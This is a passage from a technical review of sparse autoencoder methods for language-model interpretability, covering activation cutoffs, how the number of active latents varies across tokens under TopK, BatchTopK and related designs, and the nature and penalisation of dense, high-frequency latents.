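A cutoff of 0.1 is meaningful only if the scale of the activations is specified. Multiplying a latent's activations by a positive constant and dividing its decoder direction by the same constant, as in the previous section, can move activations across the cutoff.

Published dictionaries differ in scale. Yin and colleagues found that the decoder directions in SAEBench's ReLU dictionaries for Pythia-160m had lengths between 0.45 and 0.74, and rescaled them all to length 1. For JumpReLU dictionaries, they divided each latent's values by its threshold and multiplied its decoder direction by the same threshold. Every active value was then greater than 1, so a cutoff of 0.5 would remove none of them, even if it would have removed some before the rescaling.

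There are two obvious ways to put latents on a common scale. The first is to multiply each value by the length of its decoder direction, which gives the size of the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction. The second is to divide each value by the largest value that the latent reaches on a large sample of text. The two can disagree, as they do for these three invented latents, all active on one token:

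| Latent | Value | Decoder length | Contribution | Largest value in sample | Fraction of largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.08 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 80% |
| Q | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 6 | 5% |
| R | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 20 | 5% |

A cutoff of 0.1 on the raw activations removes P, even though P contributes more than Q and is close to its own maximum. A cutoff of 0.2 on the contributions removes Q. A cutoff at 10% of each latent's maximum removes Q and R, even though R contributes the most.

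Contribution is the better scale for questions about reconstruction, but the fraction of the latent's maximum activation is better for questions about meaning. People usually label a latent from its strongest examples and want to know whether the label still holds when the latent fires weakly. The maximum tends to grow with sample size, so a high percentile of the latent's non-zero activations would be a more stable denominator.

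A latent's contribution also needs to be measured relative to the activation's length. Chaudhry and colleagues rescale each activation to a length of $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is its number of entries. This length is 22.6 for Pythia 70M and 64 for Llama 3.1 8B, so with decoder directions of length 1, a contribution of 0.1 is 0.4% of the activation's length in Pythia and 0.16% in Llama. During fine-tuning, Yin and colleagues instead divide all activations by a single factor that makes their typical length 1, so a contribution of 0.1 would be 10% of that length.

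Raw thresholds are also hard to compare. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found much higher thresholds in BatchTopK dictionaries than in JumpReLU ones. The BatchTopK thresholds fell as L0 rose, as expected if a lower threshold lets more latents activate, but the JumpReLU thresholds increased. They suggest that this increase may partly offset encoder biases, which also grew with L0. If so, a JumpReLU dictionary with a higher threshold does not necessarily let fewer latents activate.

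### Plotting L0 against the cutoff

Even in good units, any single ε is somewhat arbitrary. Plotting the thresholded L0 at many cutoffs is more informative. This takes only one pass over the data, because the same stored values work for every cutoff. The figures below are invented, with ε given as a percentage of the activation's length.

| Dictionary | ε = 0 | 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
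| ReLU with L1 | 90 | 64 | 38 | 27 | 12 |
| JumpReLU | 50 | 50 | 49 | 33 | 14 |

The ReLU dictionary has almost twice as many active latents as the JumpReLU dictionary by the usual L0, but fewer when we count only latents that each contribute at least 1% of the activation's length. This cutoff removes more than half of the ReLU count, whereas the JumpReLU count barely changes until the cutoff passes the lowest JumpReLU thresholds.

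If the curve is flat at the left, the choice of ε hardly matters there, and ordinary L0 is a fair summary. If the curve falls steadily from the start, as it does for the ReLU dictionary, no cutoff is natural, and a paper should report the curve or at least three points on it. Another option is to use an effective count, which avoids the cutoff by giving small values less weight.

### Removing weak activations and measuring the damage

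The curve and the sizes of individual contributions are not enough to determine whether weak latents matter, because their combined effect also depends on their directions. Suppose that 100 latents each contribute 1% of an activation's length. If their directions are orthogonal, their sum has 10% of the activation's length, and removing them all adds a squared error of about 1% of the activation's squared length. If they all point the same way, their sum is as long as the activation itself. Real dictionaries fall between these two cases.

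So the way to find out is to remove them:

1. Choose a cutoff in contribution units, set every value at or below it to zero, and decode the remaining code.
2. Measure the reconstruction error and the new L0.
3. Put the reconstruction into the language model and measure its prediction loss.
4. Repeat for a range of cutoffs, and compare each result with a dictionary that reached the same L0 through training.

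The fourth step matters because almost any removal does some damage, so we need to check whether it does less than usually comes with a lower L0. Removing the same number of randomly chosen active latents would be a sensible control. Pruning can even improve the reconstruction, as in the toy example from the introduction, where removing the stray 0.2 made it exact.

Removing weak activations with a cutoff does not seem to help much in practice. In one early experiment on a layer of Pythia-70M, a cutoff halved L0 but raised the model's prediction loss by about 0.08 and also increased reconstruction error. If the weak activations had only been fitting noise in the network, removing them should not have changed the prediction loss. A single cutoff for all latents worked better than a separate cutoff for each one. Since the decoder directions had equal length, the single cutoff was effectively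 a cutoff on the size of each latent's contribution to the reconstruction.

For a sense of scale, Yin and colleagues list TopK dictionaries for Pythia-160m with 16,384 latents. The reconstruction raises the model's loss by 0.235 at an L0 of 40 and by 0.353 at an L0 of 20, so training for half the L0 adds 0.118. The models and dictionaries are too different for a close comparison, but an increase of 0.08 looks more like the usual effect of using fewer latents than the effect of removing unnecessary ones.

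Gao and colleagues trained ReLU dictionaries with different L1 penalties, then applied either TopK or a fixed threshold at test time. Sometimes a dictionary with a low penalty and a cutoff did better than one trained with a higher penalty to a similar sparsity. Shrinkage is a plausible reason, since a higher penalty also weakens the strong latents, while a cutoff leaves them unchanged. In those cases, the dictionary's original L0 is a poor guide to how sparse it can be, because a user can lower it after training and do at least as well as by training with a higher penalty.

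For TopK dictionaries, a fixed threshold did as well as TopK below the training L0 but worse above it. TopK dictionaries in general tended to overfit to the $k$ used in training. Training with several values of $k$ at once, called Multi-TopK, made larger values of $k$ work better at test time. So removing the weakest latents of a TopK dictionary is fairly safe, but lowering its threshold to admit more latents brings in activations that were never trained to be useful.

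Removing a weak latent that matters only in rare contexts could have a large effect on the loss for a few tokens but barely change the average over millions. Researchers who care about rare behaviour should also look at the worst-affected tokens.

### Whether weak activations mean the same as strong ones

Weakly active latents can be useful for reconstruction and still be hard to interpret. Early evidence comes from a dictionary for a one-layer language model, in which one latent responds to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired. That share was only 25% when the latent was barely active and rose to 98% when its value was above 5.

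By this measure, the label "Arabic script" is nearly always right for strong activations but right only 25% of the time for the weakest. That is still almost 200 times the base rate, so even the weakest activations carry information. A cutoff would make the latent more precise, but it would miss some real Arabic text.

Part of the apparent decline may come from the test. Another latent in the same dictionary responds to DNA sequences. All ten randomly chosen examples with an activation above 6 were DNA, whereas many weaker examples failed an automatic test for DNA. The test missed sequences that contained spaces or punctuation, so some of the examples that failed were probably DNA too.

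Reading all the latents active on one token gives a similar impression. In the Pythia-70M dictionary, if 20 latents fired on a token, roughly the five strongest made sense, and the rest made progressively less sense. This was one researcher's informal judgement, made without blind ratings, and it does not show that the other 15 were noise. A weak activation might reflect a faint presence of the concept, overlap with another latent's direction, or a second meaning absent from the strongest examples.

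Common interpretability scores are not designed to tell these apart. *Beyond the Hard Budget* uses the Monosemanticity Score, which it describes as the similarity between the images that activate a latent most strongly. A latent could score high and still fire weakly on unrelated images most of the time. A better test would sample examples from several bands of activation strength, hide the strength from the raters, and report how often the label fits in each band. It should also report the number of activations in each band, since a label that fails only on the weakest tenth of activations is much more useful than one that fails on the weakest nine tenths.

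## Reporting how the count varies from token to token

Even with an agreed cutoff, mean L0 reduces millions of counts to one number. For example, one hypothetical dictionary might have 50 active latents on every token, while another has 20 on half of the tokens and 80 on the other half. Both have a mean L0 of 50, but the second never has close to 50 active latents on any token.

### Costs that depend on the spread

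Some work and storage requirements are the same for both dictionaries. Someone who reads the label of every active latent on 1,000 tokens reads 50,000 labels with either one. A file that stores an index and a value for each active latent is the same size, and the decoder adds up the same number of directions. These requirements grow in proportion to the count, so only the mean affects them.

Other costs grow faster than the count. A researcher who wants to know how latents interact has to look at pairs that are active together, and a token with $k$ active latents has $k(k-1)/2$ of them. That is 1,225 pairs on every token in the first dictionary. In the second it is 190 on half of the tokens and 3,160 on the rest, an average of 1,675. For a mean L0 of $\mu$ and a variance of $\sigma^2$, the average number of pairs is

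$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{k(k-1)}{2}\right] = \frac{\mu^2-\mu+\sigma^2}{2}$$

The standard deviation in the second dictionary is 30, so the variance of 900 adds 450 pairs.

The spread also matters to readers who limit how many labels they read. A reader who stops after 50 labels per token misses nothing in the first dictionary, but in the second misses 30 of the 80 active latents on half of the tokens. Those missed activations are 30% of the second dictionary's total.

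People who study a latent through the tokens that activate it mostly see tokens with many active latents. In the second dictionary, 80% of all activations occur on tokens with 80 active latents. The token of a randomly chosen activation therefore has 68 active latents on average, even though the mean L0 is 50.

Even if latents fired independently of each other, the count would vary from token to token, with variance $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the firing frequency of latent $i$. This variance can't exceed mean L0. With a mean of 50, the standard deviation would be at most about 7, and roughly 80% of tokens would have between 41 and 59 active latents. A much wider spread means latents tend to fire together.

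### Distributions in trained dictionaries

A TopK dictionary has the same count on every token, unless fewer than $k$ pre-activations are positive. In *AdaptiveK*, Yao, Zhang and Du (2025) found that the count in TopK dictionaries for Pythia-160M was exactly $k$ for values of $k$ from 20 to 320, but was often lower than $k$ at 640.

A constant count of active features is a strange assumption. One of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic data sets has five features, each active in 40% of samples. If the features fired independently, exactly two would be active in only 35% of samples, and a TopK dictionary with $k = 2$ would have the wrong count on the other 65%.

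BatchTopK counts vary a lot. Bussmann and colleagues' histogram for one dictionary shows a single active latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others, with a separate peak at the low end. They attribute this peak to the start-of-sequence token because, as they explain in their earlier post on the method, *BatchTopK a simple improvement for TopK SAEs*, it contained about one token in 128 and their sequences were 128 tokens long. Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, found the same two peaks with a very similar method. His dictionary for GPT-2 small had about 10 active latents on the start-of-sequence token, though one should be enough because that token's activation is identical every time.

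The count should also vary from token to token in JumpReLU dictionaries, because each latent fires or not regardless of how many others do. The histogram could plausibly look like BatchTopK's, but one would have to measure it, since each latent's separate threshold could widen or narrow the spread.

### Sharing a fixed budget between tokens

Letting the count vary can reduce the error without raising mean L0. Suppose one token has three latents with values 4, 0.5 and 0.2, and another has three with values 3, 2.5 and 2. If all the directions are orthogonal and of length 1, and each token's three latents reconstruct its activation exactly, leaving out a latent adds the square of its value to the squared error.

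| Selection | Kept on first token | Kept on second token | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, $k = 2$ | 4, 0.5 | 3, 2.5 | 0.2² + 2² = 4.04 |
| BatchTopK, $k = 2$ | 4 | 3, 2.5, 2 | 0.5² + 0.2² = 0.29 |

TopK uses a latent on the first token to reduce the error by 0.25, although using it on the second would have reduced the error by 4. *Priors in Time* (2025) expresses this with Lagrange multipliers. Here, a multiplier is the reduction in error needed to justify one more active latent. TopK has a different multiplier for each token, while BatchTopK has one for the whole batch. The L0 penalty in JumpReLU training also has a single multiplier, $\lambda$, so it gives the same incentive to use latents where they reduce the error most.

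Ayonrinde describes choosing an architecture as choosing how to constrain this budget. TopK limits the number of latents active on each token. His Feature Choice dictionaries limit the number of tokens on which each latent fires. His Mutual Choice dictionaries, like BatchTopK, limit only the total number of activations.

All these methods assume that larger values matter more, which Ayonrinde calls the Monotonic Importance Heuristic. The assumption holds exactly in the example because the directions are orthogonal. When directions overlap, two large values may be partly redundant, and a small value can be crucial in some contexts. *Distribution-aware feature selection for SAEs*, by Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues, describes a related problem called the "activation lottery", in which a few latents with very large values fill the budget and displace more informative ones. Tokens with long activations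 have a similar advantage, so it matters that Ayonrinde first rescaled every activation to length 1.

Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK consistently outperformed TopK, but the reason is hard to establish. They trained both on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B with $k$ set to 16, 32 and 64. At the same $k$, BatchTopK had a lower reconstruction error and degraded the model's predictions less. The results were mixed against JumpReLU, whose count also varies. BatchTopK did better on both measures for GPT-2 small, but on Gemma 2 2B it had the better prediction loss only at $k = 16$. We would expect these mixed results if much of BatchTopK's advantage over TopK came from the variable count.

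The start-of-sequence token can't explain much of the gain. Even if that token needed no latents, a dictionary with $k = 32$ would free only 32 latents for the other 127 tokens, or about a quarter of a latent each. Most of the gain must come from differences between ordinary tokens or from a change in what the dictionary learns. Some evidence supports the second explanation. Applying BatchTopK selection to a dictionary trained with TopK gave poor results, as did the reverse, so the selection rule affects which latents training produces. The post says its results come from a single sweep and could be a fluke, though the later experiments on Gemma make that less likely.

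Ayonrinde also reports that his dictionaries recover more of GPT-2 small's loss than TopK dictionaries at equal sparsity. However, he trained the Mutual Choice dictionaries with an extra loss term to revive underused latents, and he made the Feature Choice dictionaries by fine-tuning the Mutual Choice ones. Either change could improve a dictionary even if every token used the same number of latents.

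### Predicting the count from the input

In BatchTopK, the count for each token is just the number of its values that exceed a threshold. *SoftSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) calls this variation "largely incidental" and trains a small network to predict the right count $\hat{k}$ for each input. Choosing the $\hat{k}$ largest latents has no useful gradient with respect to $\hat{k}$, so during training *SoftSAE* multiplies the latents by smooth weights between 0 and 1 that add up to $\hat{k}$. A penalty discourages the average $\hat{k}$ from exceeding a target. Because the dictionary can still pass information through latents with tiny but non-zero weights, the last phase of training freezes the predictor and switches to ordinary TopK selection with the predicted count.

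They compared the result with other dictionaries on image embeddings from CLIP. The measured L0 drifted above the target for every method except TopK, so a comparison at equal $k$ is unfair to TopK. To correct for this, the table uses linear interpolation between neighbouring TopK results to estimate how much TopK would have explained at the other method's measured L0.

| Target $k$ | BatchTopK: L0 | Variance explained | TopK at that L0 | SoftSAE: L0 | Variance explained | TopK at that L0 |
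|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 61.9 | 0.867 | 0.865 | 62.6 | 0.865 | 0.866 |
| 140 | 152.8 | 0.943 | 0.940 | 149.3 | 0.935 | 0.938 |
| 220 | 235.2 | 0.977 | 0.974 | 223.5 | 0.968 | 0.971 |

At a target of 140 active latents, BatchTopK seems to explain 0.010 more of the variance than TopK, which explains 0.933. About 0.007 of that comes from having 13 more active latents than TopK. The remaining advantage is real but small, and SoftSAE has no such advantage. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK beat TopK even without correcting for the number of active latents, explaining 0.831 of the variance with 19.5 latents against 0.828 with 20.

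Stępień and colleagues argue that SoftSAE's benefit is better latents, and they report less absorption than its competitors at high L0. But at the lowest target, $k = 20$, its absorption score was 0.299, worse than TopK's 0.255 and much worse than the 0.105 of a Matryoshka dictionary, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing width. SoftSAE also took 6 hours to train on Gemma, compared with 2.5 for the others.

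Yao and colleagues instead set the count by estimating how complex the text is. They had GPT-4.1-mini rate passages from 0 to 10 on qualities such as vocabulary, syntax and density of ideas, then trained a linear probe to predict the rating from the activation of a passage's last token. A fixed S-shaped function converts the predicted rating into a count between 20 and 320. For example, a rating of 3.18 gives 95 latents, and 5.39 gives 187.

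They report lower reconstruction error than seven other kinds of SAE at equal sparsity, across language models of several sizes. They trained all the dictionaries in that comparison on only 250,000 activations, about 15 per latent. SAEBench used 500 million tokens, and the ranking might change with that much training.

Their own tests also suggest that the allocation contributes little. On Gemma 2 2B, they varied the steepness of the S-shaped function:

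| Steepness | Lowest to highest count | Mean count | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 143 to 225 | 188 | 0.738 |
| 6 | 96 to 291 | 214 | 0.743 |
| 12 | 58 to 315 | 232 | 0.742 |

Between the first row and the last, the range of counts tripled and the mean rose by 44, but the variance explained rose by only 0.004. In another test, raising the maximum count increased the mean from 214 to 313 and the variance explained from 0.743 to 0.768. At that rate, 44 extra latents alone should have added about 0.011. If anything, giving complex text a larger share of the latents made reconstruction slightly worse.

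### Matching the length of the code to the length of the activation

Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, get the count from geometry. If an activation is exactly $x = \sum_i z_i d_i$, where the directions $d_i$ have length 1, then

$$\|x\|_2^2 = \|z\|_2^2 + \sum_{i \ne j} z_i z_j\, (d_i \cdot d_j)$$

If the active directions are orthogonal, the last term disappears and the code has the same length as the activation. So their method, top-AFA, adds latents in decreasing order of value until the code's length approaches the activation's. In the introduction's toy example, the activation (3, 0.5) has a length of 3.04. The latent with value 3 gives the code a length of 3, and adding the latent with value 0.5 makes its length equal to the activation's. The method then stops, correctly leaving out the stray latent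 with value 0.2.

The method works less well when directions overlap. If two latents with value 1 have directions with a dot product of 0.8, their sum has a length of 1.90, but the code has a length of only 1.41. It would then add latents that the reconstruction doesn't need.

Lee and colleagues prove that the squared lengths differ by at most $\varepsilon(D-1)\|z\|_2^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest overlap between any two directions. For a dictionary with 16,384 latents, this bound is useful only if $\varepsilon$ is well below 0.0001. Inactive latents add nothing to the sum, so one can replace $D$ with the number of active latents, but with 50 active latents $\varepsilon$ would still have to be well below 0.02. In practice, positive and negative overlaps may largely cancel, so the method can work better than the bound suggests.

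Lee and colleagues claim that Top-AFA reconstructs about as well as TopK and removes the need to choose $k$. Mean L0 then becomes a result of training, as in a ReLU dictionary. Mean L0 still matters when the count can vary, because the feature mixing that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found when L0 is too low also occurs in BatchTopK dictionaries.

### Which inputs have high counts

The count is most clearly predictable for the start-of-sequence token. For other inputs, most of the evidence comes from the two designs that predict a count, and their predictions are not equally informative.

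Yao and colleagues show that complex passages get more latents, but their formula guarantees this whenever the probe works. The probe works moderately well, with a correlation of 0.72 between predicted and actual ratings on Pythia-70M. This is evidence that activations encode complexity, but it doesn't show that complex text needs more latents. Nor do the counts assigned at different positions show that later tokens need more. On Gemma 2 9B, the assigned count rose from 267 at the 10th token to 282 at the 100th and 290 at the 1,000th. An increase is plausible because later tokens have more context to represent, but the probe was trained only on the ends of long passages.

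SoftSAE's predictor learns only from the reconstruction error and the budget, not from complexity ratings, so its counts are better evidence of what the dictionary needs. Images of a single object on a plain background, many of them birds, had the lowest counts, and images with several objects or writing had the highest. For text, Stępień and colleagues report higher counts for sentences that take more context and knowledge to understand. These examples were hand-picked from the extremes, so they may exaggerate how well the count follows complexity overall.

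They also edited complex images to see what would lower the count. Covering parts of an image with black rectangles lowered it, but blurring or filling in the background lowered it more, apparently because the rectangles' sharp edges add content. A high count can therefore reflect something odd about the input rather than rich meaning.

### What to report

A paper should give the median and the 10th and 90th percentiles along with the mean. This takes one line and distinguishes the two dictionaries at the start of this section, since the 10th and 90th percentiles are 50 and 50 for one and 20 and 80 for the other. The standard deviation is also worth including because it lets readers calculate the average number of active pairs.

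A histogram can show features of the distribution that percentiles don't. A dictionary with counts spread evenly from about 12 to 88 would also have percentiles of 20 and 80, but without the two separate groups. The start-of-sequence peak in Bussmann and colleagues' histogram covers less than 1% of tokens, so the 10th percentile would not show it.

Counts by token class help explain the histogram and make results comparable across data sets. Useful classes include start-of-sequence tokens, punctuation, common words, names, numbers, code, and a few ranges of position. If a dictionary averages 40 active latents on prose tokens and 90 on code tokens, its mean L0 is 45 on data with 10% code and 65 on data with 50% code. Two groups could report these different means for the same dictionary, and only the counts by class would show that their results agree.

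For BatchTopK, these measurements all require the test-time threshold. Selection by batch fixes the mean count in each batch, so a difficult document that fills a whole batch can't have a higher mean than an easy one that does. The count on each token also depends on which other tokens are in the batch.

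## Accounting for latents that fire on many tokens

Two tokens with 50 active latents each may share most of those latents or none, and L0 is 50 either way. Most trained dictionaries contain some dense, or high-frequency, latents, usually defined as those that fire on more than 10% of tokens. A few dense latents can make up much of L0, and researchers disagree about whether they are a defect of the dictionary or a correct description of the network.

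### How much of L0 comes from dense latents

As the introduction noted, mean L0 equals the sum of the latents' firing frequencies. To derive this, write $\mathbf{1}[z_i(x_t)>0]$ for a number that is 1 if latent $i$ fires on token $t$ and 0 otherwise, and swap the order of the two sums:

$$\text{mean } L_0 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\mathbf{1}[z_i(x_t)>0] = \sum_{i=1}^{D}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[z_i(x_t)>0]\right) = \sum_{i=1}^{D}p_i$$

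So each latent adds exactly its own firing frequency to mean L0, even if latents tend to fire together.

Suppose a dictionary of 16,384 latents has a mean L0 of 50, and ten latents fire on 90% of tokens. Those ten add 9 to the mean L0, which is 18% of the total, though they are only 0.06% of the dictionary. The remaining 16,374 latents add 41, so each fires on 0.25% of tokens on average. In a dictionary with a mean L0 of 20, ten such latents would make up 45% of the total.

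The ten dense latents matter even more in studies of which latents fire together. If latents fire independently, about a third of all active pairs in this dictionary include at least one of these ten.

The usual histogram of firing frequencies hides all this, because it counts latents, and a bar for ten latents out of 16,384 is too short to see. A cumulative plot weights each latent by its frequency instead:

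1. Count the tokens on which each latent fires, and divide by the number of tokens.
2. Sort the latents from most to least frequent.
3. Add up the frequencies in that order, and plot the running total against frequency on a logarithmic axis.

The height of the curve at any frequency is the part of L0 that comes from latents firing at least that often, and the curve ends at mean L0. Here are invented figures for the dictionary in the example:

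| Firing frequency | Latents | Added to L0 | Running total | Share of L0 so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 10 | 9 | 9 | 18% |
| 10% to 50% | 40 | 8 | 17 | 34% |
| 1% to 10% | 600 | 15 | 32 | 64% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 5,000 | 15 | 47 | 94% |
| Below 0.1% | 10,734 | 3 | 50 | 100% |

The 50 dense latents make up 0.3% of the dictionary but account for a third of its L0. More than 10,000 of the rarest latents, which are most of the dictionary, together add only 3 to L0.

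### Why the training loss allows them

In 2025 research notes from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues use the same identity to explain why dense latents appear. An L0 penalty adds $\lambda$ to the loss for each firing, so one latent that fires on every token adds as much as twenty that each fire on 5% of tokens. A very similar argument applies to TopK dictionaries, which fix the total number of firings through $k$.

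The reconstruction error, however, encourages training to learn frequent latents. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that generates synthetic activations from known features, each with its own firing probability, notes that very frequent features dominate the reconstruction loss, while very rare ones are difficult to learn. If a network has a direction that varies on every token, a dictionary that doesn't represent it has an error on every token.

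This explains why dense latents can lower the loss, but it doesn't show whether they correspond to anything the network uses. Training might also merge many rare features into one frequent latent if that lowers the loss.

### Evidence that dense latents reflect the network

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied dense latents, using a cutoff of firing on 10% of tokens. They worked mainly with Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU dictionaries for the language model Gemma 2 2B. From it they used the dictionaries with about 16,000 latents trained on the residual stream, the vector to which each layer adds its output. They also trained their own TopK dictionaries on a billion tokens of web text.

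Many dense latents turned out to come in antipodal pairs, which are two latents with nearly opposite directions. An SAE needs two latents for a quantity that can be positive or negative, because latent values can't be negative. To measure how close a latent $i$ comes to having an opposite, Sun and colleagues compared its encoder and decoder weights with those of every other latent:

$$s_i = \max_{j\neq i}\ \text{sim}(e_i, e_j)\cdot\text{sim}(d_i, d_j)$$

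Here $e$ and $d$ are the encoder and decoder directions, and sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones. The score is close to 1 if both similarities are close to −1. Two nearly identical latents would also score close to 1, but Sun and colleagues found no such pairs. Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The trend also held in TopK dictionaries and in GPT-2.

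An earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reports that the two latents in a pair never fire together, so their frequencies sum to at most 1 and the pair adds at most 1 to L0. (The ten latents in the example above could not include such a pair, since each fires on 90% of tokens.) A dictionary that allowed negative values could replace each pair with one latent, reducing its width without changing L0.

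Sun and colleagues then tested whether dense latents depend on the activations or only on the training method. They took a dictionary for layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, and found the subspace spanned by its dense latents. They removed this subspace from the activations and trained a new dictionary on what was left. As a control, they trained another dictionary after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents. They ran both versions at dictionary widths of 16,384 and 32,768.

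Almost no dense latents formed at either width after the dense subspace was removed, while the control still had many. The number of dense latents levelled off within the first 100,000 steps, and more training did not remove them.

This is good evidence that something in the activations causes dense latents, but weaker evidence that each dense latent is a feature. The control matched the number of latents removed, but the dense subspace probably contained much more of the activations' variance, and any strong signal that varies on every token would produce latents that fire often. A control that removed the same amount of variance would be more convincing.

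The workshop paper also found that retraining from a different seed gives the same dense subspace but different latents within it. Sun and colleagues suggest this happens because latents that fire together on most tokens can swap their directions for mixtures of those directions and still reconstruct well, and sparsity does little to favour one set of directions over another. A dense latent may therefore mix two real signals, such as the distance from the last full stop and the distance from the last line break.

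### What the dense latents do

Sun and colleagues sorted dense latents into six classes with automatic tests:

| Class | What the latents follow | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or input | Rank correlation with the distance above 0.4 in size |
| Context-binding | A main idea of the current text, which differs between texts | Steering along the latent changes the topic as predicted in over 75% of cases |
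| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token | Over 0.2 of the encoder weight in the ten weakest output directions |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes or suppresses share a first letter |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Word type predicts firing with an AUC above 0.75 (0.5 is chance) |
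| PCA | The direction in which activations vary most | Cosine similarity with that direction above 0.75 |

Some of these latents are easy to accept as dense features. A model always needs its approximate position in the sentence, so it makes sense for it to represent that position on every token.

The nullspace latents look like noise when you read the text they fire on, but some have a clear function. When Sun and colleagues removed the direction of one pair, the model's predictions became more confident. The effect was much smaller when they froze the model's normalisation step, which rescales each activation by its size. So the model seems to use this direction to adjust its confidence by changing the size of the activation.

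The context-binding class is the most surprising. One pair of latents seemed to separate facts about a casino from a search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model along each latent while it continued a text, then asked a second language model whether the result resembled the passages on which that latent had fired. For the eleven pairs that worked best, the second model rated 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the passages came from the same text, and 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. The latents may track whichever topic is current, though Sun and colleagues can't rule out a general property that is hard to put into words.

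Together, these classes explain less than half of the dense latents. In the last layer, nullspace latents make up 40% of the dense latents and alphabet latents 20%, so the proportion explained must be lower elsewhere. Calling the PCA latents "explained" is also generous, because we can know that a latent follows the direction of greatest variance without knowing what that direction means. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of rare features.

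We can use the paper's counts to estimate how much dense latents add to L0. The 21 alphabet latents make up 20% of the dense latents in the last-layer dictionary, so there are about 105 dense latents in total. Each fires on more than 10% of tokens, so together they add at least 10 to L0. The last two layers have more dense latents than the middle of the model, where the proportion is stable, so dense latents may account for quite different shares of L0 in different layers.

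### The case that they are a defect

Smith and colleagues were more concerned with whether people can understand dense latents. They had a language model write an explanation of each latent from examples, then use it to predict how strongly the latent would fire on new text. Each latent's score was the rank correlation between the predicted and real values. In dictionaries at every sparsity level, latents that fired more often tended to score lower.

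An average over all latents barely registers this problem. Smith and colleagues imagine a dictionary in which almost every latent detects a specific pair of words, while a small remainder of uninterpretable latents does all the reconstruction. Its average score would be excellent. They recommend weighting each latent's score $q_i$ by its firing frequency:

$$\bar{q} = \frac{\sum_i p_i q_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

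The denominator is mean L0, by the frequency identity, and the result is the expected score of a randomly chosen active latent. Suppose the 50 dense latents in the table above score 0.1 and all the others score 0.7. The ordinary average is 0.698, but the weighted average is 0.496, which better reflects the scores of the latents a reader would see active.

But a low score does not show that a latent is a defect. A scorer that looks for a pattern in the text would do badly on latents that regulate confidence and on context-binding latents. For the latter, Sun and colleagues obtained specific explanations from examples in one text but vague ones from examples in several. The two groups' findings are compatible because a dense latent can be real and still be of little use to a reader.

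### Penalising frequency

To remove dense latents, Smith and colleagues changed the sparsity penalty of JumpReLU dictionaries to

$$\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{D}p_i\left(1+\frac{p_i}{\omega_0}\right)$$

where training estimates each $p_i$ from the current batch. The first term is the ordinary L0 penalty. The second grows with the square of the frequency, and $\omega_0$ sets the frequency at which it becomes as large as the first. With $\omega_0 = 0.1$, a latent that fires on 0.1% of tokens costs 1.01 times its usual amount, one that fires on 10% costs twice as much, and one that fires on 90% costs ten times as much. In the example with ten latents at 90%, those ten account for 18% of L0 but about two thirds of this penalty.

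A simpler option would be to penalise only the squares of the frequencies. For a given mean L0, this amounts to minimising the variance of the frequencies, because

$$\sum_{i=1}^{D}p_i^2 = \frac{(\text{mean } L_0)^2}{D} + D\cdot\text{Var}(p)$$

Smith and colleagues advise against pushing all latents' firing frequencies towards the mean because it leaves a dictionary with few rare latents as well as few dense ones. Losing the rare latents would be harmful, since a latent for an unusual concept should fire rarely.

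They tested their penalty on dictionaries with 131,000 latents, trained on chat data at layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, with $\omega_0$ set to 0.1 or 0.01. The penalty largely eliminated latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens and left the rest of the frequency distribution almost unchanged, particularly with $\omega_0 = 0.1$. Reconstruction at equal L0 was slightly worse than with the ordinary penalty but still compared well with TopK dictionaries and Gated dictionaries, which compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly.

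The effect on interpretability was less clear. Unweighted scores showed no consistent pattern. With frequency weighting, the new penalty tended to score better than the ordinary one, though Gated dictionaries seemed best at low L0. Scores fell as L0 rose for almost all the other dictionaries, but scores for dictionaries trained with the new penalty began to rise beyond a certain L0. Smith and colleagues had no good explanation for this.

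They also warn that the penalty may just split a dense latent into several less frequent ones that are equally hard to understand. For example, ten latents that each fire on a different 6% of tokens could replace one that fires on 60%. Their combined contribution to L0 would still be 0.6, and the reconstruction could be identical. But the penalty with $\omega_0 = 0.1$ would fall from $4.2\lambda$ to $0.96\lambda$, and no latent would exceed the 10% cutoff.

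A reader made a related objection in the discussion of *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the note that introduces the penalty. If dense latents are the axes of a space that the network uses on most tokens, splitting them moves the dictionary further from the network even if interpretability scores improve. The reader also asked why the spread of frequencies should matter, since the ordinary penalty at least relates to the length of a description of the activations. The response was that such splitting was plausible, but that an ad hoc training method is acceptable if the evaluation measures what one cares about. The reader doubted that automated interpretability scores measure that.

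A direct test would be to take the dense subspace from an ordinary dictionary and measure how well a penalised dictionary reconstructs it. If several latents with similar directions now reconstruct the subspace together, the penalty has split the dense latents. If the reconstruction error within the subspace has grown, the penalty has removed information.

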